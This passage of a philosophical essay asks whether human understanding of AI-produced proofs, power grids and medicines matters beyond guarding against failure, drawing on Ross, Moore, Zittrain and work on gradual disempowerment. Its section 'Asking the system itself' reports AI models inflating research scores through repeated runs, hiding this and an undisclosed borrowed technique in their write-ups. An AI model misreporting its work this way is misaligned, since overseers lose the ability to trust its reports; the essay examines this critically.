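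Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and would change the definition of a proof. They hold that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight, so Alpöge's code does not qualify. This definition seems too strict, because people now know that the hypothesis is true, whatever we call the code. De Toffoli and Duede also concede that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. A good human proof has usually given mathematicians both assurance and insight, and it is clearer to say that the Lean proof gave them a great deal of assurance and very little insight.

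Hadari and Koberda distinguish four dimensions of mathematical inquiry, which help to show what was missing:

- **Knowledge** is the body of results available to mathematicians, with the arguments and evidence for them.
- **Understanding** is a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together, clear enough that people can question it.
- **Making sense** is fitting whole theories into the rest of mathematics, which can change both the theories and the rest.
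- **Figuring out** is finding the language and concepts that make a confused situation intelligible. Their example is the seventeen-page letter in which Robert Langlands set out ideas that mathematicians are still pursuing.

When the proof passed its checks, mathematicians gained the knowledge that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein, Adriazola and Holtz are working towards understanding the proof. Making sense of it would take longer, since number theorists would have to decide which of its constructions belong in textbooks and which older theories now look like special cases. Alpöge and Claude figured out the proof together, and Alpöge's description of the final weeks suggests that Claude did a large share of the work. Other mathematicians can still come to know the result, understand the proof and make sense of it, but nobody else can be the first to figure it out.

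### Usefulness, credit and curiosity

Mathematicians clearly wanted to understand the proof, but it is harder to say whether they wanted this for its own sake. After 1976, someone who asked for a better proof of the four-colour theorem might just have wanted to be sure that the theorem was true. Doubt is a poor explanation for the effort to understand the 2026 proof, because checks had confirmed the result before most of that effort began.

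People also did not have to understand the proof to gain its most obvious benefit. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Before it was proved, the mathematician Ken Ono told Science News that with a proof, "many results that are believed to be true will be known to be true". Those results became secure on 21 November.

A better explanation is that people hoped to use the method again. In September Tao (2026) had worried that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. He doubted that a solution would do much for weather forecasting, and his concern was for the field itself, which grows when people learn new techniques from hard problems. On 29 November *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method of the Riemann proof to many other number systems,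 with the help of three published theorems. A mathematician who saw a method produce a new result in nine days would have good reason to learn it, even if she put no value on understanding in itself.

But the same result weakens this explanation. Axiom published it while Rubinstein's guide still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses, and three days before Holtz published a derivation with its main bound missing. McBurnett writes that AI did much of the searching, drafting and formalising behind all of these efforts, including Axiom's. Further results may not have to wait until people have digested the earlier ones. It is hard to be confident from one example, especially since the people at Axiom may have understood the method better than anyone had yet explained in print. But if AI systems regularly extend methods that no human has digested, and mathematicians go on digesting those methods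 anyway, usefulness will no longer explain why they do it.

Some of the effort was probably also for credit, since anyone who explains the most famous proof of the century will get attention. Sanderson says he wants outsiders to see what mathematicians contribute now that machines can generate proofs, and people in that position have an incentive to say that understanding was the goal all along. Thurston's essay is better evidence that it was. He put human understanding at the centre of mathematics in 1994, when no machine threatened his job, and he complained that explaining things to others brought mathematicians little credit.

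Two smaller signs suggest plain curiosity. Alpöge's proof covers a whole family of functions related to the zeta function, but Rubinstein's guide covers only Riemann's original case. This suits readers who want to know why the hypothesis is true better than those who want the most powerful tool, although people often learn a method on its simplest case first. The number theorist Jack Thorne also gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge, and the lecture theatre could barely hold the audience, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Probably few people there expected to use theta lifts in proofs of their own.

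Suppose, though, that everyone who worked on the proof did so only to get further theorems. Why would they want those theorems? Most will never help to build or cure anything, and someone who only wanted more true theorems could ask an AI system for the next one. If mathematicians want the later theorems because they would help them understand more mathematics, then the first proof's usefulness to them depends on their valuing understanding for its own sake.

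That would still show only what mathematicians value. A hedonist can accept this and still say that mathematicians digest proofs because they enjoy it, and that nothing of value would be lost if they came to enjoy something else just as much.

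## The case from risk, and what remains when the risk is removed

The case from risk is the argument that people need to understand AI-built systems to detect, correct and survive their failures. People get hurt when medicines, power grids and courts fail, and those who understand a system are often better at preventing that. By contrast, if nobody ever worked out why the Riemann proof succeeds, number theorists would be disappointed but unharmed. The argument gives understanding only instrumental value, so its strength depends on whether people could get the same protection another way.

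### Five kinds of protection

The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares using an unexplained answer to taking out a loan, because people get the benefit at once and put off finding out why the answer is right. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain thinks relying on unexplained answers is often worthwhile, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism. But he worries that machine learning lets people do this in almost every field at once and lose track of what they have yet to explain.

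Suppose an AI system designs and runs a city's power grid, and no engineer can explain why it sends power where it does. Engineers who understood the grid might notice an error before it caused a blackout. Zittrain points out that people with a theory get advance warning of trouble, because they can see when the theory stops fitting the facts. A system's good record doesn't provide that warning. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier, which was good at recognising ordinary cats, labelled it guacamole with complete confidence.

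Understanding also helps people repair an error, which can be much harder than noticing it. In 2011 an unremarkable used biology book was on sale on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Anyone could see that the price was wrong, but the cause was unclear until the biologist Michael Eisen worked it out. One seller always charged 99.83 per cent of a rival's price, while the rival charged 127.059 per cent of the first seller's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent. Either rule alone would have been harmless. Once Eisen had explained the error, anyone could have fixed it by setting a maximum price.

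A grid can also run exactly as designed and still do the wrong job. It might keep costs down by letting the supply to one poor district fail in every heatwave. Engineers who knew how it ranked districts could check, before the summer, whether it served the city's goals. A resident who lost power could use the same knowledge to contest the reason for the decision, not just the outcome.

Finally, people who understand a system have a better chance of carrying on if someone suddenly withdraws it. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model was unavailable to the public in June 2026 because of a US export-control directive. Heidari and Mohseni argue that, in the extreme, humanity's survival depends on being able to rebuild, revise or replace the systems it relies on.

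People could get some of each protection without understanding:

| Protection | What could replace understanding | Where the replacement is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | Alarms, and other AI systems that monitor results | Failures that nobody thought to measure |
| Repairing errors | Going back to an older version | Faults that the older version shares |
| Checking that a system serves human ends | Measuring outcomes and asking people how they are doing | Harms that build up slowly |
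| Contesting decisions | Rejecting a decision because of its results | Objections to the reasoning |
| Carrying on after a withdrawal | Written instructions and spare systems | Problems that the instructions do not cover |

Experts miss faults even in systems they understand well. The case from risk therefore has to show that people are safer with understanding than with the best replacements for it.

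### Asking the system itself

An obvious replacement is to ask the AI system whether anything is wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gives a reason for caution. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a better technique for training AI, and gave each 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after Epoch adjusted for its extra running time.

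The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

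The problem extended beyond two models. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human technique, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique without disclosing this. In a separate study, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

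Future systems may describe their work more honestly, but people will need a way to check this without relying on the descriptions. Some of this checking does not require understanding. Epoch could have exposed the inflated scores by rerunning each technique and measuring the result. But its researchers had to know the field to see that an idea was borrowed, or that an impressive mechanism did almost nothing. In a future where no one understands the solutions, people could still catch a system that exaggerated its results, but they would find it much harder to catch one that gave a false explanation of them.

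### When institutions stop needing people

A whole society can also go wrong while each of its systems does what its operators ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, firms and governments will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

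A loss of understanding would make such a decline harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues describe markets too complex for people to regulate and laws that citizens cannot follow without AI help. Officials who wanted to review an AI system's decisions might need even more AI to do it. People might not recognise the harm in time, or might no longer be able to reverse it. Among other remedies, the paper proposes requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough that people can navigate law, institutions and science themselves.

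But the argument depends more on power than on understanding. Workers may know exactly why a factory no longer needs them and still be unable to do anything about it. Citizens who could reliably vote a system out would have a good deal of protection even if they did not know how it worked. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes it and a similar scenario, pointing out that both assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence.

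The comparison stipulates that people in the opaque future can change course as easily as people in the understood one. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this could last for decades. If they are right, steering towards the opaque future would be unwise, but that would not show that understanding is valuable in itself.

### A small calculation

A simple model shows what the case from risk depends on. Suppose a system has a hidden failure with probability *p*, and the failure causes a loss *L* unless people catch it in time. They catch it with probability *d1* if they understand the system and *d2* if they do not. The expected loss is *p* × (1 − *d1*) × *L* in the understood future and *p* × (1 − *d2*) × *L* in the opaque future. Subtracting one from the other gives:

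extra expected loss in the opaque future = *p* × (*d1* − *d2*) × *L*

Suppose a system has a 0.01 chance of a hidden failure that would kill 100 people unless someone catches it, and that people catch it with probability 0.6 if they understand the system and 0.1 if they do not. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 with understanding and 0.9 without it, so the lack of understanding adds 0.5 expected deaths.

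These numbers are invented, but the formula is still useful. As *p* falls to zero, so does the extra loss. The extra loss also disappears if alarms and backup systems raise *d2* to 0.6, even if failures stay as common. But a small *p* doesn't guarantee a small extra loss if a failure could do enormous harm. If a failure would kill a million people, a one-in-a-million chance of it again gives an extra expected loss of half a life.

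A society can weigh this figure against what it would give up to explain the system. If finding the explanation would delay a treatment and two people would die as a result, the risk in the example would not justify the delay. Zittrain suggests keeping a "balance sheet" of the unexplained answers people rely on, so that they can concentrate on the dangerous ones and not worry about why an AI-generated pizza recipe tastes good. Heidari and Mohseni would give priority to findings whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, and to those that many other findings depend on. Both proposals would first address cases where *L* is large.

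The model probably understates the value of understanding. Engineers who understand a design can remove faults before anyone uses it, which lowers *p* as well as raising *d1*. The model also treats each system separately, but systems interact. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Pharmacologists who know how the drugs work can pick out the combinations most likely to be dangerous. Without that knowledge, Zittrain notes, people often discover bad interactions only after the drugs are on the market.

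### Being safe and being known to be safe

A system can be safe even when no one can know that it is. Suppose the city's grid has no hidden faults, but on the engineers' evidence *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02. Their best estimate is 0.01, so they should plan for an extra expected loss of half a life, even though the true figure is zero. They will be right to pay for backups that they never need.

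For a fair comparison, then, the systems in the two futures must be equally safe, and people must have equally good grounds for trusting them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a way to have such grounds without understanding. They were writing about computer simulations, which usually involve too many steps for anyone to check. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers can justifiably believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make a good one tomorrow. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

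Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, see whether differently built models agree, look at the history of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. On this view, a good record helps to justify trust but is not the only basis for it.

Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that high accuracy has to be backed by other evidence, including sound scientific practice, because developers can produce it through their choice of data and settings. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Durán argues that this would not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. Much of the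 supporting evidence needed comes from people who understand the subject. In the opaque future there would be few such people, and trust would have to rest mostly on measured results.

Measured results may not carry over to new conditions. Durán and Formanek claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable in a similar situation, all else being equal. Naval doctors had good evidence that fresh lemons cured scurvy, but they did not know that boiling the juice made it less effective. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) raises the same problem for AI. A model's accuracy is the chance that a belief based on it will be true, but only across the relevant set of situations, which can change.

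Updates cause a similar difficulty. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can measure how well a doctor and an AI system work together only once they know the right answers, and that it is unclear how well this performance holds up when developers update the AI. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the same record may make either a doctor or an AI system seem more reliable, depending on the level at which someone compares them, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level.

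These objections show that a record is weaker evidence than it looks, but they do not show that understanding is necessary. Theories can also fail in new conditions. Someone with a good theory can work out in advance which changes are likely to matter, while someone with only a record has to run new tests. If conditions change slowly and tests are easy to run, testing may be enough.

The Riemann proof shows that people can sometimes have excellent grounds for trusting a solution they understand almost nothing about, provided they can state exactly what it must show and have a way to check every step. Engineers might get similar assurance about a power grid if they could state exactly what a safe grid must do. Such a statement would be much harder to write for an economy or a legal system. Kulveit and colleagues note that it is not even clear what it means for a large, complex system to serve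 the interests of individuals.

### What verified alignment would change

Heidari and Mohseni give three rationales for preserving human understanding, which they call intrinsic, instrumental and collective self-determination. The third holds that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue. They think verified alignment would weaken only the instrumental rationale, which concerns failures.

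They are right not to say that the risk would disappear. An AI system that pursues exactly the ends people intend can still make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and a war or a government order can cut people off from it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could also drift away from what its members want even if each of its AI systems were aligned. Removing the risk completely would also require systems that are reliable, permanently available and harmless in combination.

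Heidari and Mohseni want a check that does not depend entirely on the systems being checked. Until one exists, they think people who understand must do the checking. So people might have to understand a great deal about AI before they could safely stop understanding medicine.

Suppose they succeed, so that *p* is zero and everyone has good reason to believe it. The case from risk then gives no reason to prefer the understood future. Some people would probably still prefer it, perhaps from a lingering fear of failure. If that fear is not the reason, their preference would have to rest on the intrinsic value of understanding or on self-determination.

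### Directing what nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni argue that control without understanding is not self-determination, because people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. Part of this argument depends on risk, since people would have much less to correct if their systems never went wrong. Verified safety would therefore weaken the third rationale too, at least to the extent that it rests on correcting failures.

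The rest of the argument concerns authority. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an AI that can predict an election result with certainty. They argue that announcing its prediction could not replace the election, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This is a good reason for people to choose their own goals, but it does not show that they must understand how those goals are achieved. Their own framework seems to reflect this. They use self-determination to support the requirement that accountable humans direct research, and the other two rationales to support the requirement that humans understand the results.

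Suppose a town in the opaque future must choose between two AI-designed power grids. One fails for an hour each year, and the other never fails but costs more. The townspeople know these forecasts are accurate. They argue about whether the extra hour of power is worth the money, take a vote, and can change their minds later. Nobody can explain how either grid works, but the townspeople have still made a real decision about how to live. If they had understood the engineering, they could have had the same argument and voted the same way.

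But whoever chooses the options has a lot of power over the result, and an AI system may have considered thousands of designs before offering two. The townspeople could ask for more designs, but only if they could think of something to ask for. People often learn what they want by finding out what is possible. An engineer who understood grids might suggest that each neighbourhood generate its own power, and the town might then discover that it cared about independence. An AI system could make the same suggestion, so the town might not need the engineer, but the townspeople would then depend on the system to learn what they could choose.

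Some decisions may also be hidden in the way the grid works, such as whose power to cut when there isn't enough for everyone. The townspeople can vote on this if they know who will lose power and how often, even if they don't know how the grid produces those outcomes.

Zittrain describes a world in which this kind of knowledge would be missing too. Insurance prices change by the minute, employers use AI to choose staff, and people ask their own AI systems what to do next. One system advises its owner to wear blue because a hiring system favors it. She can still choose her goals, such as finding a job, but she cannot see how anything she does affects her chances, so she has to leave most of the planning to someone or something else.

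Law is the hardest case for self-determination without understanding. A pill works on a patient who knows nothing about it, but people can follow a law for themselves only if they understand what it requires. Suppose AI systems wrote perfectly just laws too complicated for anyone to grasp, and each person's phone told them what to do. People would be safe and fairly treated, and they could vote to keep the arrangement. But they could not debate whether a particular rule was fair, because they would know only what it required of them that day, so their vote would be more like choosing a good guardian than governing themselves.

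Self-determination therefore gives people a reason to understand their laws and the choices open to them, even when ignorance would do no other harm. It gives them much less reason to understand how their medicines work. Townspeople who knew what each treatment would do for them, and could freely accept or refuse it, would not become noticeably more self-governing if one of their doctors learned the chemistry behind it.

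## Comparing two worlds to test whether understanding has value in itself

If AI-found medicines are safe and patients can freely accept or refuse them, the one remaining reason to want doctors to learn the chemistry is that it might be worth knowing for its own sake. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued briefly for a similar view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He concluded that four things are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to virtuous people, and knowledge. He supported including knowledge by comparing two imaginary universes.

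### Ross's two universes

Both universes contain the same amount of virtue and the same amount of pleasure, and virtuous people get the same share of the pleasure in each. But in one of them, which we can call the learned universe, people understand the laws of nature far better than people do in the other, the ignorant universe. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the learned universe was better. His argument has five steps:

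1. The two universes are equal in virtue, in pleasure and in who gets the pleasure.
2. They differ only in how well people understand nature.
3. The learned universe is better.
4. So understanding makes it better, and does so without producing any extra virtue or pleasure.
5. So understanding is good by itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross held that basic truths about value are self-evident, much like mathematical axioms, to anyone who is mature enough and pays them enough attention. He did not try to prove that the learned universe is better.

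The understood and opaque futures fit the same pattern as Ross's universes, since they are equal in welfare, safety, consent and the power to change course. If Ross is right about his universes, it is natural to think that the understood future is better.

But the two comparisons differ slightly. People in the ignorant universe know little about nature in general, while someone in the opaque future might understand gravity, evolution and the chemistry of stars as well as any scientist today, and be ignorant only of why her pills and power grid work. Whether her ignorance matters as much as theirs depends on which kinds of knowledge are worth having.

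In a lecture, Hurka (2024) contrasts knowing a fundamental law of physics with knowing how many blades of grass are on a lawn. He thinks the second kind of knowledge has some value in itself, but so little that it is almost never worth the effort of acquiring. Like Ross, he thinks knowledge is better the more general it is. He adds that a truth can be general because it covers a great many things or because a person has used it to explain many other truths.

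A theory of how the immune system fights viruses would do well on both counts. The reason a wireless chip has one odd-shaped patch of metal and not another may be closer to the blades of grass. Ross's argument therefore supports the understood future more strongly if AI-built solutions rest on general principles that people could learn and use elsewhere. If each solution works because of thousands of unrelated details, people who mastered those details would gain much less.

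### Parts and wholes

G. E. Moore, whose method of isolation Ross borrowed, reached a different conclusion. When he considered knowledge as if nothing else existed, he found little or no value in it. But he thought it was an essential part of the greatest goods, which he took to be affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things.

These views are compatible because Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have alone. He called such wholes organic. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as an example. The emotion it excites would probably not be worth much to someone who was not conscious of any of the notes, and hearing the notes without feeling anything would not be worth much either. Hearing the music and being moved by it is worth far more than the sum of those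 two values.

Moore uses landscapes to show how truth can add value in the same way. One person admires a beautiful landscape and rightly believes it is real. Another only imagines such a landscape and knows it. A third admires an equally beautiful landscape that does not exist but believes it does. Moore thinks all three are enjoying something good, but that the first is best off and the third worst off.

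Moore could therefore agree that the learned universe is better, and even that understanding makes it better, without agreeing that understanding is good by itself. For example, a biologist may correctly understand how the immune system recognises a virus and be moved by it. Her understanding may contribute a great deal because it is combined with admiration for something worth admiring. The same understanding in a bored colleague might make the universe hardly any better.

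Shelly Kagan described the general problem in his 1988 article *The Additive Fallacy*. Philosophers often compare two cases that are alike except for one factor, find a moral difference, and conclude that the factor has the same weight in every case. Kagan pointed out that this assumes each factor adds or subtracts its own fixed amount, when factors may combine in other ways. He was writing about right and wrong acts, but we can make the same mistake when comparing worlds.

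Suppose one theory holds that understanding adds five points to the value of a world, and another that it makes the happiness in a world worth 5 per cent more. The theories agree about happy worlds and disagree about joyless ones:

| | Understanding adds 5 points | Understanding adds 5 per cent to the value of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness 100, with understanding | 105 | 105 |
| Happiness 100, without understanding | 100 | 100 |
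| Happiness 0, with understanding | 5 | 0 |
| Happiness 0, without understanding | 0 | 0 |

The last step of Ross's argument fails because both theories imply the same answer when we compare two happy worlds, but only the first implies that understanding is good by itself. The world with more understanding could be better because of that understanding, even if understanding would be worthless in a world that contained nothing else.

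The failure does less damage to the case for the understood future than it might seem. In the sense used here, something can be valuable in itself even if it has that value only in combination with other things. Both theories in the table imply that a happy world becomes worse if its people lose their understanding but stay just as happy. People are well off in both the understood and the opaque futures, so Ross only needs to be right that understanding makes such a world better.

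Kagan's point does limit what the comparison shows about other circumstances. Someone who prefers the understood future can't infer that a poor country should care as much about explanations as a rich one. Even if the two comfortable futures seem equally good, understanding could still have value for people whose lives contain less of everything else.

### Hedonists and other doubters

A hedonist will say that the learned universe is no better than the ignorant one. Hurka thinks hedonists have a strong case that pleasure is good but a much weaker one that nothing else is. He notes that Freud refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly, and that many people sometimes prefer knowing the truth to something more pleasant. But a hedonist can reply that Freud made a mistake.

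Neil Sinhababu has a more interesting argument for hedonism, based on where ethical judgements come from. As *Is pleasure the only intrinsic good* (2009) explains, he traces most of them to people's emotional reactions to the world and the rest to introspection, in which people attend to what their own experiences are like. He distrusts emotional reactions because they have led people to so many conflicting moral views, but he thinks anyone who attends to pleasure can tell that it is good. The feeling that Ross's learned universe is better looks like an emotional reaction, so on this view it is weak evidence.

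But ignoring such reactions only removes some evidence that understanding is good, without adding any evidence that it isn't. Introspection may show that pleasure is good, but it can't show that nothing outside a person's experience is. A hedonist could answer that, without evidence for other goods, we should accept the theory that posits the fewest goods. Hurka sees no reason to expect the truth about value to be that simple, and this part of the dispute seems to depend on how much one trusts simplicity as a guide in ethics.

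Another group of doubters think that what is good for people is getting what they want. On this view, people in the opaque future who longed to know how their medicines worked would be worse off than people in the understood future, but after a few generations there might be nobody left who wondered. Some of these philosophers instead consider what people would want if they were rational and fully informed. On that version, the understood future could still be better, though it is hard to say what a fully informed person would want to be told.

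Other critics accept Ross's question but doubt that anyone can answer it, because understanding brings pleasure, and so the universe with more understanding would inevitably contain more pleasure. Ross met a similar objection when he compared a universe of virtuous people with one of vicious people. He replied that the virtuous universe might also contain more disease, which would make the total pleasure in each equal. Similarly, we can imagine that scientists in the future with understanding enjoy explaining things, but that everyone there has slightly more illness, enough to offset the extra pleasure. If that future still seems better, the reason can't be that it contains more pleasure.

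The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists could also reply that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure for the disease eventually. People who understood medicine might likewise cure the hay fever. To rule this out, we would have to compare the two worlds' complete histories, from the first person to the last, and stipulate that the totals are equal.

Such a stipulation is easy to write down but much harder to imagine. A reader who tries to picture two complete histories will probably picture a lively laboratory and a dull clinic instead, and prefer the laboratory because the people in it seem to be enjoying themselves more.

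It may be easier to start from the familiar world and take something away. In *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine removing people's knowledge of themselves while keeping everything else, especially happiness, as constant as possible. He argues from this that self-knowledge is valuable even when it makes nobody happier. But self-knowledge is so bound up with friendship, regret and ambition that it is hard to remove without changing those as well. People's understanding of the power grid would be easier to isolate, because most people never had any and have hardly noticed, but this also suggests that the loss might be small.

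### Where the preference might come from

A reader who has followed all the stipulations may still prefer the future in which people understand the solutions. That preference might come from fear, from attachment to the way things are now, or from being the sort of person who tends to read about such questions.

Fear may well be affecting our judgement here, since it may persist even when we are told to assume that there is no danger. Moore had a similar worry about knowledge, most of which he thought matters chiefly as a means. To stop this from influencing his judgement, he imagined a person who forever enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company that do not exist. The illusion never ends, so it can never lead to disappointment. Moore still thought this universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company were real, in part simply because the person's beliefs were false.

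We can remove the danger from the two futures by putting them in the past. Suppose astronomers find the remains of two civilisations that flourished for ten thousand years, until their stars burned out, without ever having a medical disaster. One could explain its medicines and the other could not. Nothing can go wrong for either of them now, so if the civilisation that understood its medicines still seems to have had the better history, fear is a poor explanation for that preference. But the preference may well be weaker than it was when we imagined the two worlds as our own possible futures, and if so, some of the original preference was probably due to fear.

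In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a check for attachment to the present. The test is to ask people who think it would be bad to have less of something whether it would also be bad to have more. Anyone who objects to both has to explain why the present amount is the best. Most people who dislike the idea of understanding less about their medicines would be glad to understand more, so they pass. But an explanation of how lithium works would also help patients, so people may want one without valuing understanding in itself.

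The test is fairer when run from inside the opaque future, where explanations have no use. Suppose a society has relied on unexplained cures for three hundred years. An AI system then finds a way to teach people how the cures work, and one town can open a school for this. The lessons would take time people would otherwise spend on something equally enjoyable, and they would make nobody healthier or safer. Should the town open the school?

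Many people would probably say that the school should open, which suggests that the preference for understanding does not depend entirely on where we start. But fewer would call it a tragedy if the school never opened, though many are appalled by the thought of a society losing the same understanding. Attachment to the present would produce this difference, since people tend to mind losing something more than never having had it. Asking the woman herself would not help, because if she didn't care, that could be due to her own attachment to the world she grew up in.

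Ross is especially open to the charge that the preference belongs to intellectuals. He treated the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, just as observations are the data of science. Such people have usually spent years acquiring knowledge, and many make their living from it, so we would expect them to value it. He also accepted that research into the history of a moral belief can discredit it, and suggested that some of people's strongest moral revulsions might be left over from forgotten totems and fetishes.

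This bias makes agreement among philosophers weak evidence, though their preference could still be right. It would help to hear from people with less at stake. Most people value some truths for more than their usefulness. For example, they would rather know whether their friends like them, even if the answer might hurt. But these truths concern their own lives. It is much less clear that people outside universities would give up anything to have somebody understand the power grid.

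### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to give people any experience they like. A user could have all the pleasure of writing a great novel or making a friend without doing either. As Hurka explains, hedonism implies that a life spent entirely on the machine would be ideal, and Nozick and many others find that idea repellent. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, mentions related cases, including a happy spouse whose partner is deceiving her and a man whose supposed friends secretly despise him. She writes that most philosophers assume that well-being depends on more than mental states, and that they take examples like these to prove it.

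Unlike people in the experience machine, people in the opaque future are not deceived. Their world can sound like a mild version of the machine because they have the benefits of medicine without the understanding that used to come with them, but a patient there knows that nobody can explain her pill, and the pill really does cure her. Hurka lists real knowledge, achievement and attachments to other people among the things that the machine excludes. The opaque future has real friendships, plenty of room for achievement, and a great deal of knowledge about what works, and it lacks only explanations of why it works.

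Moore's three admirers of landscapes are a closer comparison. The patient has no belief about how her pill works, so she has neither the true belief that Moore thought made things better nor the false belief that he thought made things worse. The future would be more like the experience machine if AI systems kept patients contented with false explanations. Those patients would feel they understood their medicines, and on Moore's ranking they would be worse off than patients who knew they did not.

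People who would refuse to use the machine have good reason to reject hedonism, so they can't appeal to hedonism to dismiss Ross's argument. But they may have refused because they wanted real friends or wanted to write a real novel, and the opaque future offers both. Hawkins's examples, too, involve people who are wrong about something central to their own lives, such as their marriage, which is very different from knowing that you don't understand how a medicine works.

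### Putting a price on understanding

Even if the understood future is better, it might be only slightly better. To find out how much someone values understanding, we can imagine making life in the understood future gradually worse until that person finds the two futures equally good.

Suppose everyone in both futures lives for 100 good years. Now shorten the lives in the understood future, and suppose that the two seem equal once people there live for 99 and a half. Understanding is then worth half a year out of 100, or 0.5 per cent of a good life, to each person. If there are 10 billion people, simple addition gives:

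10,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000,000

On this calculation, understanding is worth 50 million whole lives. The result depends heavily on the starting judgement. If someone would give up only 18 days instead of six months, the total falls to about five million lives, and few people could say confidently which they would choose. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits, though only some people in the understood future can explain the systems. If one person in a thousand could, and the value went only to them, the total would be 50,000 lives.

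Many philosophers would object to adding up losses across different people. Ten billion people could each give up six months of life for understanding, or 50 million could lose their whole lives. The number of years lost is the same, but the second arrangement seems monstrous. T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match and is getting painful electric shocks. The station can't rescue him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because the viewers' small pleasures don't add up to something that outweighs his agony.

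People who defend addition can reply that societies make such trades all the time. Governments build motorways knowing that some people will die on them so that millions of others can travel faster, and few people would close every motorway for that reason. But each driver accepts a small risk for their own benefit, so the motorway is more like the arrangement in which everyone gives up six months. The figure of 50 million lives is therefore misleading if it suggests that so many deaths would be acceptable, because someone who would give up six months of her own life to live in the understood future has not agreed that a stranger should die for it.

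The value of understanding also may not grow in proportion to how much of it there is. Hurka argues that if a truth's value rose in proportion to how much it covered, knowing one scientific law would be implausibly valuable, so the extra value must shrink and eventually reach a limit. He also suggests that learning another truth of a familiar kind may add very little. He is discussing what one person knows, but something similar could hold for a society, where the first thousand people to understand a vaccine might matter much more than the next million.

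If Moore is right about organic wholes, the value of a world may not be the sum of the values of its parts. Oliveira (2016), in *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value*, argues that an intuitive and widely accepted way of calculating the value of whole worlds has undesirable consequences. He proposes an alternative, based partly on Ross's ideas, in which some things can suppress the value of others.

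Ross would probably have thought 0.5 per cent too low. He ranked virtue highest, then knowledge, then correct opinion that falls short of knowledge, and pleasure last. If this ranking means that no amount of pleasure could make up for a loss of knowledge, the understood future would remain better however much pleasure we removed from it.

Critics have focused on Ross's similar claim about virtue, that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". This implies that a world full of pain is better than a world full of pleasure if the happy world contains just one more minor sin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to believe and suggests that Ross should have let any good outweigh any other in the right circumstances. A strict ranking of knowledge over pleasure would be at least as hard to accept, because it would imply that one more theorem is worth a year of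 toothache for everyone in the world.

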